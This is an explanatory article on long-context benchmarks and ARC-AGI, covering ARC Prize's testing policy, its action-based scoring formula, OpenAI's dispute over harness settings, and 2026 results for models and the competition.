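The original test does not have that drawback, because the needle and the question stay the same while the text grows. Chroma kept the format for its own experiments for this reason. The test is also easy to scale, since software can produce a version of any length without human labelling. Anyone can run Kamradt's code, and Chroma made 194,480 calls to models in its study.

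Failing such an easy task is also more informative than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of models that handle long documents well pass the test, and 90% of those that handle them badly pass too. A pass then raises the odds that a model is a good one by a factor of only 1.1, while a failure lowers them by a factor of 10. Any test that nearly everything passes is similarly uneven. This makes the needle test useful for catching faults, such as software that silently cuts off the end of a long file. The cause of a failure still needs checking, as Claude 2.1's refusals showed.

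Kamradt offered the test as a check of recall and claimed nothing more for it. The exaggerated idea that a green grid means a model can use everything in its context window comes more from how companies presented their scores than from Kamradt.

By 2026 Anthropic was using other tests in its launch documents. Agentpedia gives GraphWalks results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, released in June. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with texts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. On the simpler task of naming the nodes that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens, so part of GraphWalks is nearing saturation too.

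The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists only ProgramBench. The card also includes a version of that benchmark for teams of agents.

Researchers still use needle tests, mostly in harder forms. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to a million characters, very roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the needle as evidence for its answer. In one variant, a second needle contradicts common knowledge, which helps to detect a model that answers from memory instead of from the text.

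Small open models also still score low enough on NoLiMa for it to measure improvement. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare ways of making such models attend to the relevant part of a text. Unmodified, Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. The paper's own method raises the score at 32,000 tokens to 8.3%, and raises the larger Qwen2.5-7B's score at that length from 17.2% to 29.1%.

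## How Kamradt and ARC Prize check and explain ARC-AGI scores

Kamradt designed the needle test himself, but François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, the benchmark behind ARC Prize, which Kamradt heads. Chollet founded the prize with Mike Knoop, and Kamradt led the 2024 competition with Bryan Landers. Kamradt became president in January 2025 and joined the two founders on the board, according to ARC Prize's announcement.

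By then the benchmark was well known. In December 2024 Kamradt had appeared in OpenAI's livestream announcing its reasoning model o3, after ARC Prize tested the model on ARC-AGI-1. Knoop and Chollet wrote a few weeks later that nearly everyone in tech had heard of ARC-AGI.

### Three generations of puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs its benchmarks around tasks that people still learn better than machines do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes all three generations of the benchmarks.

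ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old ones does not help. People need about 30 seconds per task, but language models did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grid but has harder rules, which the solver may have to combine or apply in sequence. People take about 300 seconds per task.

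ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is easy and works as a tutorial. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of these games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. So 100% is the share of games that some people completed, and an individual player may well get stuck.

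### From a model's run to a verified score

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out how the foundation checks a commercial model:

1. Staff write a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. Web search and code execution stay off unless the file lists them.
2. They run the model on the semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish. A commercial model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider's computers receive the tasks. The foundation therefore requires an agreement that the provider will keep none of the data.
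3. They use the score from a single run, without averaging over several.
4. They calculate the cost from the provider's public prices.
5. For ARC-AGI-3 they may use two harnesses, meaning two versions of the software that feeds the model observations and carries out its actions. The standard harness is minimal and the same for every provider, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the provider's own features for keeping reasoning and managing long conversations.
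6. The foundation publishes the result within 30 days of the model's public release. For ARC-AGI-3 it adds replays of the games.

The third step has the same weakness as Kamradt's needle grids. An ARC-AGI-3 score is much steadier than one grid cell because it averages results from 55 semi-private games, but without repeat runs, a gap of a point or two between models is little evidence of a real difference.

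The foundation accepts that some secret tasks may leak over time, which is one reason it plans a new benchmark roughly every year. A model can also learn the format without seeing any secret task. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grid to ARC-AGI's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. For ARC-AGI-3, it made the secret games different from the 25 public ones.

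AI laboratories also help pay for the tests. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five of them were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3 and said that "donating to the nonprofit does not impact verification scoring for donors". Under its policy, sponsors get no access to secret tasks and cannot delay a result, and staff with a personal interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about it. Three outside academics review the method, but not each result. Outsiders can read the testing code and rerun it on public tasks, but they cannot repeat a verified score because that would require the secret tasks.

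### Counting actions against a human baseline

On the first two benchmarks, an answer is right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how quickly a player learns, by counting actions. For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it, ranks them by the number of actions they used and makes the middle one the baseline. If *h* is that baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took, then

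level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Take a level with a baseline of 20 actions. A model that finishes in 20 scores 100%. One that takes 40 has a ratio of 0.5 and scores 25%, because the formula squares the ratio. The foundation chose the square so that a model twice as slow as a person would not get half the credit. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures elsewhere. (The paper gives 115% as the highest level score, but by its own formula the maximum is about 132%.)

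Later levels count for more. In the paper's example of a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 to 5 and total 15. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it earns 1 + 2 + 3 + (4 × 0.25) = 7 of the 15 points, or 47%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15.

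To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline on a level. This barely lowers the model's score, since finishing at that point would earn only (1/5)², or 4%, of the level's credit.

A score of 100% is well above what an ordinary player achieves, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level and playing somewhat slowly lowers the score a lot. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

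### The dispute over OpenAI's settings

In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how the foundation had tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

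The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. People need about 50 actions to finish one level that the foundation describes, so the harness could delete the first frames before a model finished that level.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning, and it used compaction, which replaces the older conversation with a shorter version instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI argued that these settings better show how the model performs in practice because its own products use them. Anthropic's added line in the needle test had also greatly changed a score without any change to the model.

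ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one setup without provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had favored a bare setup since the benchmark's release, arguing that a future AGI would not need outside help designed for the task. It also had evidence for this position. Researchers had built a harness around three of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game because their preparation happened to suit that game, but the model stayed at 0% on a different game.

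That argument is a good one against harnesses built for the benchmark, but OpenAI's settings were not built for it. Chollet made the same distinction in his reply, ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and accepting general settings that any customer can use. He said that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if the foundation reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, and it was one on the narrow question of memory.

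The claim in The Decoder's headline compares OpenAI's result on the public games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5's score on the semi-private set, but the two sets differ in difficulty. The foundation describes the semi-private set as harder in its paper and the public set as harder in its testing policy.

### Kamradt on GPT-6 Astra

The foundation soon had results from both setups on the same secret games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, Kamradt reported these scores and costs:

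| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness (thousand $) | Cost, provider adapter (thousand $) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

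Kamradt wrote that the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its provider built for it. He believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

In the bottom row, with reasoning effort at "none", the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points, even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from managing the conversation better. The maximum reasoning setting was the cheapest with either harness, although more reasoning usually costs more. This may be because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. All twelve runs exceeded the testing policy's limit of $10,000 per run, and Kamradt gave no reason for the exception.

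He calculated that the foundation had paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but its best standard run cost about $475 per game and its best adapter run about $342, averaged over 55 games.

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This result is stronger than it sounds because the baseline counts only people who finished the level. Kamradt wrote that the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. Instead, the best models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person once they understood it.

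He also studied the notes Astra carried from turn to turn. In one game it wrote its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms identified by their colour numbers. Other notes recorded where the controls were, or the turn number together with the player's position and direction. Kamradt had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. He called them an improvised algebraic shorthand, but did not call them a programming language. The notes are good evidence that the model kept track of rules and objects. They do not show how much the shorthand helped, because Kamradt reported no run in which the model could not use it.

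In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, fight, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Kamradt kept these results out of the comparison with humans because the human testers had no such tools.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW's headline goes too far, because Astra, the newer model, still scored eight times as high as Sol on the same harness.

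### What he thinks such scores say about general intelligence

OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce the era of AGI, according to TNW. Kamradt called the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but wrote that the foundation was not claiming Astra was AGI. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and he pointed out that the real world is more complex and open-ended. Knoop also said evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

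Kamradt had taken a similar view before the scores were high. In a 2025 talk covered in AI Engineer's *Measuring AGI* (2025), he asked how much finishing Pokémon shows about a model. He proposed a harder test, in which a model must discover the rules of a game it has never seen and its learning speed is compared with a person's. A year later, OpenAI listed a win at Pokémon among its reasons for doubting GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. By Kamradt's argument, that win was weak evidence because Pokémon is a familiar game.

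He explained this in an interview with MLOps Community. He said the human brain is the only proof of general intelligence we have, so the foundation looks for problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. If people can still come up with such problems, he said, "we probably don't have AGI".

By this argument, a model's failure to learn even one easy task is evidence that it isn't general, but a perfect score on 55 games doesn't prove that it is, because somebody might still write another game that it would fail. Critics could fairly object that the foundation can always write another benchmark and so never has to concede, and the foundation does call the gap it measures a moving target. But its standard can be met in principle, because AGI would have arrived once people trying hard to write easy tasks that AI cannot learn could no longer find any.

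### The results of 4 December 2026

In its annual competition, ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code and cuts off internet access during the test, so nobody can enter with GPT or Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% threshold on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

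Commercial models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks by July. In the competition, small teams reached that range with open systems running offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 grand prize went unclaimed.

Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this is presumably its adapter score. If so, Astra beats Fable 5.2 with adapters but trails it on the standard harness. Adapter scores are now saturated, while the standard harness still separates the leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter but 49.8% without one.

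The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. In September, Kamradt wrote that the foundation was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Faisal, the new benchmark will consist of tasks that cannot be solved without a new idea.
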